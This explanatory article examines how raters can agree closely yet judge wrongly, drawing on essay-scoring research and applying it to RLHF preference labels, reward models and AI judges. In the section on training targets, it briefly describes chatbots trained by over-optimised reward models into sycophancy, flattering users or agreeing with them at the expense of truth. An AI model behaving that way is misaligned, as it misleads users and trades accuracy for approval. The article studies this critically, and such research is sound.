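# When high inter-rater agreement hides low validity in alignment feedback

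## What do agreement and validity mean for essay scores and AI feedback?

Companies that build AI chatbots train and test them partly on people's judgements of their answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a training procedure pushes the chatbot towards the kind they choose. People who score or compare answers are called raters, as are people who mark essays in large examinations. In both fields, people have long worried that a judgement may depend on who makes it, so they report inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same judgement of the same item, or how close their judgements are. Developers also use language models, called AI judges, as raters, and the same worry applies to them.

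Raters can agree and still be wrong, though people usually treat high agreement as a sign of good data. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give a 12-kilogram toddler. The parent adds that the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram and that the syrup contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. One answer is warm and well organised, with reassurance, steps to follow and a list of symptoms that call for a doctor, but it gives the dose as 15 millilitres. The other answer gives the correct dose, 7.5 millilitres, in two flat sentences.

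The flat answer is correct. The child needs 12 × 15 = 180 milligrams, which is the amount in 7.5 millilitres of the syrup. The warm answer would double the dose. Suppose five raters compare the two answers, with a couple of minutes for each item and no particular reason to redo the sum, and all five choose the warm one. Their agreement is 100%, and a sixth rater of the same sort would make the same choice.

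### Consistent scores and meaningful scores

Agreement between raters is one kind of reliability. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe reliability as the consistency of scores over repetitions of a measurement procedure. A repetition might use a new rater, a new day or a new set of questions, and the investigator decides which of these to count. In the classical theory, a person's "true score" is the average of the scores they would get over all the repetitions. The name is misleading, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. If every rater in the pool overlooks dosage errors, the warm answer has a high "true" score despite its dosage error.

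A construct is the quality that testers want a score to measure, such as writing ability or the honesty of an AI answer. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct for a given use. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. In the syrup example, the five raters' choices are decent evidence of which answer people like to read, but very poor evidence of which answer is safe to follow. Catherine McClellan, who directed human scoring of written answers at the testing company ETS, described validity more practically as whether the decisions people make with the scores lead to the outcomes they intended.

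Examiners have two standard tools for getting raters to agree. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a description of each score level. In a calibration session, raters score sample items and adjust to agreed scores. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) explains calibration for this US graduate admissions exam as a control on "rater drift", meaning change in how raters interpret and use the criteria. Controlling drift is useful, but calibration takes the agreed scores as given. If the scores for the sample items were wrong, the session would teach every rater the same mistake.

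### Two ways for a score to go wrong

One of the two major threats to validity that Messick named is construct underrepresentation, in which an assessment leaves out important parts of the construct. An essay exam underrepresents writing ability if its raters attend to spelling and grammar but ignore the argument. A comparison of AI answers underrepresents helpfulness if raters look at tone and relevance but never check the facts.

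This happens through narrowing, a reduction in the features of an answer that influence raters' judgements. Narrowing can be harmless, since some features should be dropped, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular case is. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the Center for Assessment, cites a rubric that originally reserved a score of 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" backed by two or more clear pieces of evidence from the text. The new wording asked for "the required concept" and two supporting details. Changes of this type raised rater agreement by up to 30%, with no reported loss of validity. That may be right, but the new wording omits "accurate", so a student who names the concept and then explains it wrongly now has some claim to the 3. Whether that matters depends on what the question was meant to assess.

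The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something outside the construct. Neat handwriting can raise an essay's mark, just as length, headings and bullet points can raise an AI answer's. Messick called this "excess reliable variance". It is reliable because raters share a taste for neat handwriting, so its effect brings their scores closer together. If they didn't share that taste, the effect would look like noise and push their scores apart.

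Lee and Harris make the same point in statistical terms. They class systematic rater bias as construct-irrelevant variance, which they say rarely plays any role in estimates of reliability. They add that bias in the ability estimates many modern tests use can lower validity without affecting reliability. If an analyst does include the variance from this bias in the reliability coefficient, it counts as true-score variance and raises the coefficient.

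Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment, and both appear in the syrup example, where the raters ignored the arithmetic and let polish affect their scores. He also warned that people will dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of broader mathematical competence. Such disputes are common in AI feedback because its constructs have loose names. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean informative can be very consistent from day to day while measuring a different construct from the one the developer intended. Repeating the questions would not reveal this, so someone would have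 to find out how the rater interprets the word.

### Correcting agreement for luck

Raw agreement has a defect even as a measure of consistency. Raters can match by luck, and two people who approve nearly everything will match nearly always. The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each kept their own proportions of yes and no but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is worse than chance.

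*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports a case that shows how much the correction can change. PairPref is a set of test items for AI assistants that remember their users' preferences. Each item pairs a situation where a remembered preference should guide the answer with one where it should not. Two annotators (people who label data) independently checked 200 of these pairs. One of their tasks was to judge whether each pair made a properly controlled comparison, not to choose the better of two answers. One annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of them.

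Chance agreement is the product of the two acceptance rates plus the product of the two rejection rates: (1.000 × 0.995) + (0.000 × 0.005) = 0.995. Observed agreement is also 0.995, so the numerator of kappa is zero, and so is kappa. Because one annotator never rejected anything, the data, including the 99.5% agreement, contain no evidence that the two share an idea of what a bad pair looks like, though they may well share one.

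The same two annotators made several other judgements:

| Question | Judgements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the pair a controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

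The top two rows have almost identical raw agreement, but their kappas are at opposite ends of the range. In each PairPref pair, the preference is meant to apply in one situation and not in the other, so annotators judging whether it applies would agree only about half the time by chance, and their 99.25% agreement is far above that. When they judged whether requests were natural and answerable, one annotator rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so their agreement was slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance. Lu and colleagues write that "agreement on the dominant category does not establish agreement on the exceptions."

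Kappa is useful, particularly when the exceptions are the dangerous items, but it corrects only for chance agreement. If two raters always choose the longer of two answers, and the longer answer appears first half the time, they agree on every item and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then a perfect 1, even though neither rater has read the answers.

### How a blind spot becomes a training target

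An essay mark ends up on a certificate. A rater's choice between two AI answers goes somewhere else. Together with the prompt and the two answers, it forms a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, gives the reason developers collect such pairs. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. (The syrup question shows the limit of this. Telling the two answers apart takes the same sum as answering the question.)

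The label holds very little information. Some interfaces let raters grade the strength of their preference, and one that Anthropic used in its early work had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the developers still reduced each rating to a binary choice for training. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a model whose output is a single number for each answer. The standard link between the numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lambert sets out in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

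probability that a rater chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead for A gives A a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

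The more the raters agree, the further apart they push the two answers' scores. For a single pair considered on its own, with five raters, a 3–2 vote fits best with a gap of about 0.4 points, and a 4–1 vote with about 1.4. A 5–0 vote has no best gap, because the fit keeps improving as the scores move apart, until some other part of the training stops them. So the unanimous mistake about the syrup affects the reward model more than a split vote would have. If raters make the same mistake on many pairs, the reward model learns to give a lot of weight to polish and very little to arithmetic, and the chatbot is then trained against those scores.

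Lambert warns that systematic biases pass directly from the data into the model, and that over-optimisation (training too hard against an imperfect score) amplifies them. These biases include a preference for long answers, for certain formatting, and for sycophancy, where the chatbot flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. Sycophancy is harder to detect and correct than the other two because it reflects something in the raters themselves, often something that a developer wouldn't think to cover in the instructions.

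### Three kinds of hard case

Preference data still has value. Ghafouri and colleagues say RLHF assumes that people have preferences about the answers, that the rating task captures those preferences, and that pooling the labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept that these assumptions are plausible for many tasks, especially when one answer is clearly better. Problems arise mostly in hard cases, which fall into three kinds that need different treatment.

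In a difficult case, one answer is better, but raters often can't tell which and split between the two. Suppose two short programs for averaging a column of figures look equally tidy, but one crashes when the column is empty. Raters who don't run the programs are more or less guessing, so agreement is low even though there is a right answer. More time or a quick test would raise both agreement and accuracy.

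The syrup question is a deceptive case, in which most raters prefer the worse answer because it looks better. Agreement is high, so nobody could tell the item from an easy one by the agreement figure alone.

In a contested case, competent raters disagree because they value or interpret things differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on which history the reader has in mind, but a preference label can mark only one as preferred.

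To see how common this is, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two responses won a majority. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, the same would have happened on about 80% of prompts. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether participants recognized several legitimate points of view or were just lenient. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some gave coherent local or cultural grounds for responses that a single-winner rule would discard.

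Agreement may therefore be low because a case is difficult or contested, and high because it is easy or deceptive. Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers often filter out or downweight items on which raters disagree. Such a filter can catch the faulty program and the date of independence, but it misses the syrup because raters agree on it.

### What essay scoring can and cannot teach

Essay scoring is the obvious source of experience with these problems. Its raters, like those who compare AI answers, read open-ended text and judge it against a construct that nobody can define exactly. They also use rubrics and calibration, and their employers publish the agreement figures. Messick's theory of validity applies to AI feedback without much difficulty, because he meant his principles to cover ratings and judgements as well as test papers. He also allowed the thing being scored to be an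 object, and his examples included the "quality of artistic products".

The comparison has limits. Much of what makes an essay good is on the page, where an attentive rater can find it. Raters often can't judge the accuracy of an AI answer from the text alone, and may need a calculator, a reference book or medical training. The effects of rating errors also differ. A random error by an essay rater affects one student, who may not get a second chance, so examiners have good reason to care about agreement. In a large set of preference pairs, random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but errors from a blind spot that raters share remain no matter how many pairs the developer collects.

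Essay scores and preference labels differ most in how they are used after the rating. An essay is finished before any rater sees it. Students and teachers do learn what raters reward and adjust later essays, but this takes years, and they have other reasons to care about good writing. Preference labels are used to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to raise those scores, and the cycle repeats many times. If a confident tone raises the score and a wrong dose does not lower it, training will make the answers more confident without correcting the doses.

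## How can agreement rise while validity falls?

Low agreement does limit validity. If two raters score the same answers independently and their scores barely correlate, most of what each one writes down is noise, and noise can't track quality. Classical test theory gives the exact limit:

correlation between a score and its construct ≤ √reliability

Lecture slides from the Personality Project trace this bound to Charles Spearman's 1904 work. When raters are interchangeable, the correlation between two raters' scores can be used as an estimate of reliability. If their scores correlate at 0.50, each rater's scores can correlate with true quality at no more than √0.50, or about 0.71. If they correlate at 0.91, the limit is about 0.95.

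This is only a ceiling, so actual validity can be much lower. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, explain that a score's validity reaches the ceiling only when what it should predict is identical to its own true score. Raters would meet this condition only if what their judgements had in common were exactly the quality the developer wanted. Smits and colleagues expect validity to be much lower than the ceiling in practice, and it can fall while the ceiling rises.

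### Depth and polish

Suppose the true quality of an AI answer, T, depends on its depth, D (whether it is correct and deals with the hard part of the question), and on its surface polish, S (layout, tone and fluency):

T = 0.8D + 0.6S

D and S are independent and each has a variance of 1, so T also has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

Broad raters pay attention to both. Each reports T plus independent noise with a variance of 1, which comes from haste, mood and guesswork. Half the variance in a broad rater's scores comes from T and half from noise, so two broad raters correlate at 1/2 = 0.50. Each correlates with T at 1/√2 = 0.71, which is the ceiling.

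Now suppose their employer gives them a checklist about layout and tone. They then report only S, and because polish is easy to see, their noise has a variance of just 0.1. The checklist raises agreement between two raters from 0.50 to 1/1.1 = 0.91. It lowers validity, each rater's correlation with T, from 0.71 to 0.6/√1.1 = 0.57, because S is the smaller part of T.

The same thing happens when the raters choose between two answers. If depth, polish and noise all follow bell curves, two broad raters make the same choice on 67% of random pairs, and each picks the better answer 75% of the time. Two narrowed raters make the same choice on 86% of pairs, but each picks the better answer only 69% of the time.

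Narrowing can sometimes improve validity. If the broad raters were so noisy that they correlated with each other at less than 0.33, a single narrowed rater would be a better guide to T than a single broad one. An employer who can pay for only one rater per item, and whose raters are close to guessing, may do better having them check something simple. But that advantage can disappear with a second rater. If the broad raters' noise had a variance of 3, one broad rater would correlate with T at 0.50, compared with 0.57 for one narrowed rater. Averaging two raters would raise the correlation to 0.63 for broad raters but only to 0.59 for narrowed ones.

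### More raters, and better raters

Averaging ten raters' scores divides the variance of their independent noise by ten, but the average won't reflect depth if none of the raters assessed it.

| Scores | Reliability | Ceiling on validity | Correlation with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad rater | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One narrowed rater | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Average of ten broad raters | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
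| Average of ten narrowed raters | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.597 |

The narrowed raters' average score can't correlate with T above 0.60, the correlation between polish and T, however many of them the employer hires. The average score of the ten broad raters is exactly as reliable as one narrowed rater's score, and far more valid.

For k raters who correlate with each other at r, the general rule is:

validity of the average = validity of one rater × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

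Averaging ten raters multiplies validity by 1.35 when the correlation between raters, r, is 0.50, but by only 1.04 when r is 0.91, so averaging helps little when raters already agree. In *The Relationship Between the Number of Raters and the Validity of Performance Ratings*, Howard (2016) complains that some psychologists treat extra raters as a cure-all for inaccurate ratings. They do have evidence that averaging helps by reducing random error. In *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity*, Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger (1990) found that a simple equation predicted the validity of averaged judgements extremely accurately.

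A panel's benefit can be measured by how many independent raters it is worth. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives this number as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten broad raters make unrelated errors, so they are worth ten. The narrowed raters all miss the same depth, so their errors correlate at 0.89 and ten of them are worth 1.1.

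Real panels of AI judges fall between these extremes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, an error correlation of only about 0.2 is enough to cause this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a negligible benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. Repeated votes from a single model can add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of one Qwen3 model, so a jury of any size would be equivalent to barely more than one vote.

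Agreement can also rise for a good reason. Suppose the employer gives the broad raters more time and a calculator instead of a layout checklist. They still judge depth and polish, but the variance of their noise drops from 1 to 0.1. Two raters' scores now correlate at 0.91, and each rater's scores correlate with T at 0.95.

An employer who looks only at agreement would see it go from 0.50 to 0.91 in both cases, and couldn't tell whether validity had risen to 0.95 or fallen to 0.57. The employer would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether the raters notice a wrong dose planted in a well-written answer.

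### Four ways to raise agreement

An employer can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment by narrowing the criteria, using a coarser scale, selecting like-minded raters or dropping disputed items. The layout checklist narrowed the criteria. The other three methods can work without changing any rater's opinion.

**Coarsening the scale.** Suppose broad raters sort answers into four grades of equal size. Two of them agree 39% of the time. With only two grades, above and below average, they agree 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, from 0.18 to 0.33. But each rater's grades now contain less information, and their correlation with T falls from 0.65 to 0.56. The correlation between raters falls too, from 0.50 with fine scores to 0.33 with two grades, so an employer who reported correlations would not see any improvement.

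Using fewer classes can raise kappa substantially in real data. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compares an AI classifier of moral verdicts with human raters. Kappa was 0.35 to 0.45 with five classes and 0.79 to 0.90 with two. The higher figure is the relevant one if a study needs only the two-way distinction, but it doesn't show that the classifier can make the finer distinctions.

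Raters may also use fewer of a scale's categories without being told to. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* describes panels in which a third judge joins when two judges' scores differ by more than one point, and judges who disagree too often may lose their place. Judges who are unsure are therefore safest avoiding the extreme categories, so unusually good or bad work tends to get middling scores.

**Selecting like-minded raters.** Suppose a pool has six raters who report polish and four who report depth, all with a noise variance of 0.1. The average correlation between two raters is 0.42, and the average of all ten scores correlates with T at 0.93. The employer notices that four raters keep disagreeing with the majority and dismisses them. The average correlation between two raters rises to 0.91, but the correlation of the remaining six raters' average score with T falls to just under 0.60. The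 dismissed raters were individually better judges, as each one's scores correlated with T at 0.76, compared with 0.57 for each rater who stayed.

The scores of one depth rater and one polish rater don't correlate at all, yet their average correlates with T at 0.94. This doesn't break the square-root bound, because the correlation between raters estimates reliability only if the raters are interchangeable. These two measure different things, each very consistently.

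AI judges are an obvious source of raters who agree with each other. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation by language models, pairs of AI judges correlated at about 0.83, pairs of human raters at about 0.71, and pairs of one judge and one human at about 0.65. Selecting raters for agreement would therefore favor the AI judges. They may be the better choice, and the average of the three judges correlated with the average of the three humans at 0.78, but the judges' agreement with each other doesn't show whether they are better.

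**Dropping disputed items.** The effect depends on why the raters disagreed. Take two broad raters, whose average correlates with T at 0.82, and keep only the answers to which they gave nearly identical scores. The correlation between them climbs towards 1. If their noise follows a bell curve, the validity of the average stays at 0.82, because the size of the gap between two raters carries no information about whether both happened to be too generous. (Preference pairs behave differently, since a split vote often marks a close call.)

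The same procedure with one depth rater and one polish rater keeps the answers whose depth and polish roughly match. On these answers, the polish rater's scores correlate with T at about 0.95, up from 0.57 on the full set. Anyone who tested the polish rater on them would conclude that looking at polish is enough, because the test would contain hardly any shallow answers with good presentation, which are the ones the polish rater gets wrong.

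### The attenuation paradox

In the 1940s, psychologists noticed that reliability and validity could conflict in tests made up of right-or-wrong questions. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Measurement error weakens, or attenuates, correlations, so less error should mean higher validity. But as George Engelhard (1993) recounts in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, Ledyard Tucker had already asked what would happen if every question were perfectly reliable and equally difficult. Anyone who got one question right would get them all right, so a test of 100 questions could give only two scores, 0 and 100. The test would be perfectly consistent, but it would show only whether each person was above or below a single level of ability.

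The framework in Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) can be used to calculate how validity changes as reliability rises. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each answered correctly by half the candidates. When the questions correlate weakly, reliability is 0.80 and validity, the correlation between total score and ability, is 0.89. Stronger correlations between questions raise reliability to 0.94 and validity to 0.96. But if the questions correlate perfectly, reliability is 1 and validity drops to 0.80. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, found that validity for a 100-question test peaks when the correlation between questions is below 0.3.

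The paradox rarely arises in ordinary tests. Lord traced part of the effect to the relation between score and ability, which becomes a steep curve that a straight-line correlation describes badly. For questions of 50% difficulty, he found that the curve has a negligible effect unless the questions correlate much more strongly than usual. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954), his reply to Loevinger, Lord accepted that the paradox remains under a better measure of correlation, but thought people greatly overestimated how often it occurs in real tests. Even Tucker was reluctant to act on it. In *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Engelhard quotes his advice that "It is safer for the reliabilities to be too high."

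The original paradox applies only partly to raters. All of Tucker's questions measure the right ability, and validity falls because yes-or-no answers become redundant. Raters who give finely graded scores don't have this problem, and if they agreed perfectly because each saw T exactly, their validity would be 1. Preference votes are closer to Tucker's questions. When raters are noisy but unbiased, the size of the majority indicates how much better the winning answer is, but if all of them can detect the slightest difference, every vote is unanimous and that information is lost. A developer might gladly accept that loss to get correct labels.

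John Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, applied the paradox to raters more broadly. He objected to replacing discrepant ratings and to retraining or dismissing the raters who gave them. He argued that two judges who always gave identical ratings would act as one, so pressure to agree destroys the independent information a second rating should add. He illustrated this with invented ratings and had no outside measure of quality, so his article shows how independence is lost but not how much validity real panels lose.

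Psychologists now also use the name "attenuation paradox" for a problem closer to the depth-and-polish example. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, use it for cases where test makers choose questions that correlate highly with one another and end up covering only a narrow part of the construct. Selecting like-minded raters narrows coverage in the same way.

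Smits and colleagues showed the trade-off using 242 patients' answers to ten questions about depression. They chose one set of five questions to maximise Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how strongly questions correlate with each other, and another set of five to best predict a clinical diagnosis. The first set had an alpha of 0.80 and correlated with the diagnosis at 0.33, while the second had an alpha of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.40. The gap in validity is modest, and some of it may be chance, since the researchers chose and compared the questions using the same patients.

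They also cite a bank of depression questions built by Devine and colleagues, who left out physical symptoms such as loss of appetite because questions about them didn't fit the statistical model. The remaining questions were more alike, but older questionnaires based on expert knowledge were more sensitive to changes in patients' condition.

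## Does training essay raters change what they notice?

Examiners train raters to make their scores less noisy, and hope to leave their judgment intact. Without training, raters can disagree widely. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 raters graded 300 papers by college freshmen with no common standard. The raters were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades out of a possible nine, and 94% received seven or more. The median correlation between two raters was 0.31.

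A student's grade therefore depended heavily on who read the paper, but the raters weren't guessing. If every pair of raters correlated at 0.31, the average grade from k raters would have this reliability:

0.31k / (1 + 0.31(k − 1))

That comes to 0.69 for five raters and 0.96 for all 53. Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. Raters in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

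More than half of the variation in grades was either random or specific to one rater. To explain the rest, the researchers used factor analysis, which groups raters whose grades tend to rise and fall together, and found five "schools of thought". *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) lists these as ideas, form, flavor (roughly, the writer's personality on the page), mechanics and wording. Ideas was the largest school, with 16 raters.

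Training would do harm if it narrowed all 53 raters' judgments to mechanics, but not if it only made each rater more consistent. We can't tell from the 1961 figures how much more consistent each rater could have become, because the figures combine random errors with differences in personal taste.

### Many raters or trained raters

Examiners had already found two ways to get reliable scores from raters like these. One was to average the scores of several raters without trying to make them agree. Haswell and Elliot describe a 1940 exam in the English county of Devon, for which about 2,500 children wrote essays. Four teachers read each essay quickly and independently, and the examiner averaged their scores, however far apart they were.

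The other way was to train raters and settle their differences. Diederich did this at the University of Chicago from 1943, with two raters for each paper. He reported that after raters had marked the same four or five papers and compared their marks, they agreed more closely, though discrepancies remained. When two marks differed, the raters reread the paper together, explained their marks and agreed on a "reasoned compromise". If they shared standards fairly well, only about one paper in ten or twelve needed this.

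Both methods are forms of holistic scoring, in which each rater gives a whole essay one score. Holistic scoring owes much of its standing in the United States to *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966), by Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman of ETS. Each student wrote five essays, and five raters scored each essay on a three-level scale. Under the plan, raters would also discuss sample papers until they agreed on the ratings. The researchers found that rapid holistic scoring was reliable and added information that multiple-choice tests missed. According to *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2011), their procedures revived the essay test, which the College Board had dropped in 1941. By the 1980s, American colleges used holistic scoring widely.

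Much of that study's reliability must have come from the number of readings, 25 for each student, though it is often remembered as a success for training. Few examiners could afford that many. The version that spread used two raters for each essay, with scoring guides, sample papers and thorough training to keep their scores consistent. By the formula above, two raters have to correlate at 0.53 to be as reliable as five who correlate at 0.31, and training is a much cheaper way to reach that reliability than hiring three more people.

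Using fewer raters may leave out some schools of thought. Five raters drawn from Diederich's 53 would probably include followers of several schools. Two trained raters might represent only the school of whoever trained them, or they might still notice what they did before and just score more consistently.

### What high-agreement raters do differently

The most detailed evidence on this comes from a think-aloud study. Wolfe (2005), in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, drew on a one-week project in which 60 trained raters scored about 6,500 narrative essays by tenth-graders. After two days, he ranked the raters by how closely their scores matched those of others who read the same essays, then picked 12 at random from each third of the ranking. Each of the 36 scored the same 24 essays in a private room while saying whatever came to mind, and two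 coders classified the transcribed comments.

| | Low-agreement raters | Middle group | High-agreement raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with other raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Comments in the rubric's own words | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| Comments citing a specific detail | 27% | 18% | 17% |
| Decisions voiced before finishing an essay, per rater | 6.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
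| Kinds of feature mentioned per essay, out of four | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The high-agreement raters used language closer to the rubric's and cited fewer details than the low-agreement raters. They also tended to read the whole essay and review it before deciding, while the others more often judged as they read. But they mentioned just as many of the four kinds of feature, which were mechanics, organization, storytelling and style. Raters in every group mentioned most of these when judging a typical essay.

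This only partly supports the idea that agreement comes from narrowing. We would expect raters who had narrowed their attention to share a vocabulary and mention fewer particulars. But the high-agreement raters still commented on all four features, and if anything the low-agreement raters focused more on one of them, with 50% of their comments about storytelling compared with 44% for the high-agreement raters. The count is coarse, though, because a rater who notices a distinctive voice and a rater who notices one fancy adjective would both be counted as mentioning style.

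Members of the middle group agreed with their colleagues more than the low group did (0.80 versus 0.74), but they used the rubric's words no more often and jumped to early decisions slightly more often. Neither habit explains their higher agreement.

Wolfe's design also cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. All the raters had gone through the same training before he sorted them by agreement, and he had no recordings of how they read before it. The training may have worked better for some raters, or some may have arrived with habits that suited the rubric and would have agreed with each other anyway. Only the first explanation would give an employer a reason to spend more on training.

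Wolfe compares his high-agreement group to experts in other fields, who size up a whole problem before they try to solve it. That is a fair reading of the group's late decisions. But he also calls the group "proficient," and the only evidence of that was agreement. If one of the 60 raters had been unusually perceptive and kept noticing things the others missed, that rater would probably have landed in the lowest group.

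### Features that are hard to agree on

Wolfe and Kao (1996), in *The Relationship between Scoring Procedures and Focus and the Reliability*, also had 36 raters think aloud over 24 essays, but compared the essays instead of the raters. Scores varied more on essays that drew comments about how the writer communicated the story or about style (sentence structure, vocabulary and voice), which are abstract features that are difficult to define.

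Later research on other tests provides some support for this. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, a study of large-scale scoring, cites findings that raters agree less on longer answers and on questions that require inference. So an examiner could raise agreement quickly by asking for short answers and rewarding features that are easy to identify.

But abstract features may be just what good raters notice. *Learning To Rate Essays* (Wolfe and Feltovich, 1994) compared three better and three poorer raters, all experienced, on three essays. The better raters were more likely to discuss complex and abstract qualities, such as the writer's voice or the development of content. This is consistent with the finding about essays, since raters can disagree about the voice of a particular essay even if the best of them pay attention to voice.

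Six people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the results are not all consistent. Wolfe and Feltovich's better raters stopped more often to comment while reading, whereas the high-agreement raters in the larger project mostly saved their comments for the end. In another report on 36 raters, *Expert/Novice Differences in the Focus and Procedures Used by Essay Scorers*, Wolfe and Kao (1996) found little evidence of a link between the content raters focused on and their proficiency, though experts did process essays more fluently.

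The 1994 report contains one observation of change over time. Six novices and five experienced raters wrote definitions of three levels of a six-point rubric, then did so again later in the project. After three days of scoring, the novices' definitions had moved closer to those of the experienced raters. The novices had quickly changed how they described the levels, but they might still have read essays just as they did before.

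### Before and after training

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) compared the scores that eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters at UCLA gave before and after training. They scored overlapping sets from a pool of 60 essays by learners of English, with separate scores for content, rhetorical control and language. Before training, the inexperienced raters were harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, the gap between the groups was smaller and most raters were more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in severity remained. Both groups took the training, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

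Cushing Weigle's earlier work, from 1994, has been reported in conflicting ways. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, credits it with showing that training raised reliability because raters came to a better shared understanding of the terms and levels in the scale. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article for language teachers, lists it among studies in which training did not improve consistency between raters. The conflict may be partly because "agreement" can mean either ranking essays in the same order or giving them the same scores. Suppose one rater gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher rater gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their scores correlate perfectly, but they never give an essay the same score. Training can make both raters rank essays more consistently and still leave one a point harsher than the other. *Rater Training for Scoring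 Rubrics* also quotes Cushing Weigle's view that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other" but can make them more self-consistent.

Eckes, who studies language tests, cites one case in which differences in severity persisted in groups of raters for three years. This is unfair to students who get a harsh rater, but being harsh is different from noticing less, since a harsh rater may notice everything a lenient one does. Examiners can also estimate the harshness and correct for it.

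The clearest evidence that training can improve raters' judgments, and not just make them more alike, comes from a speaking test. Davis (2014) found that training raised raters' agreement with one another and with reference scores. If the raters had only learned each other's habits, there would be no particular reason to expect them to move closer to an outside standard. But experts set reference scores, usually using the same rubric, so the scores may miss the same things the rubric does.

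Newer research has followed raters for longer or in much greater numbers. Yan and Chuang (2022), in *How do raters learn to rate?*, tracked the agreement, consistency and severity of 30 novices through four rounds of a semester-long certification program at an American university. They link their results to a U-shaped learning curve, in which people get worse before they get better. If that is typical, the result of a before-and-after comparison depends a good deal on when the second measurement is taken.

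Practice may also make raters work more uniformly from essay to essay. *Do experience and text quality matter for raters' decision-making behaviors?* (Sahan and Razi, 2020), a think-aloud study, found that raters with little experience changed their behavior more between good and bad scripts than raters with medium or high experience did. A settled routine helps raters get through a pile of essays. It might work less well on an unusual essay that needs a different kind of reading, though the study doesn't test that.

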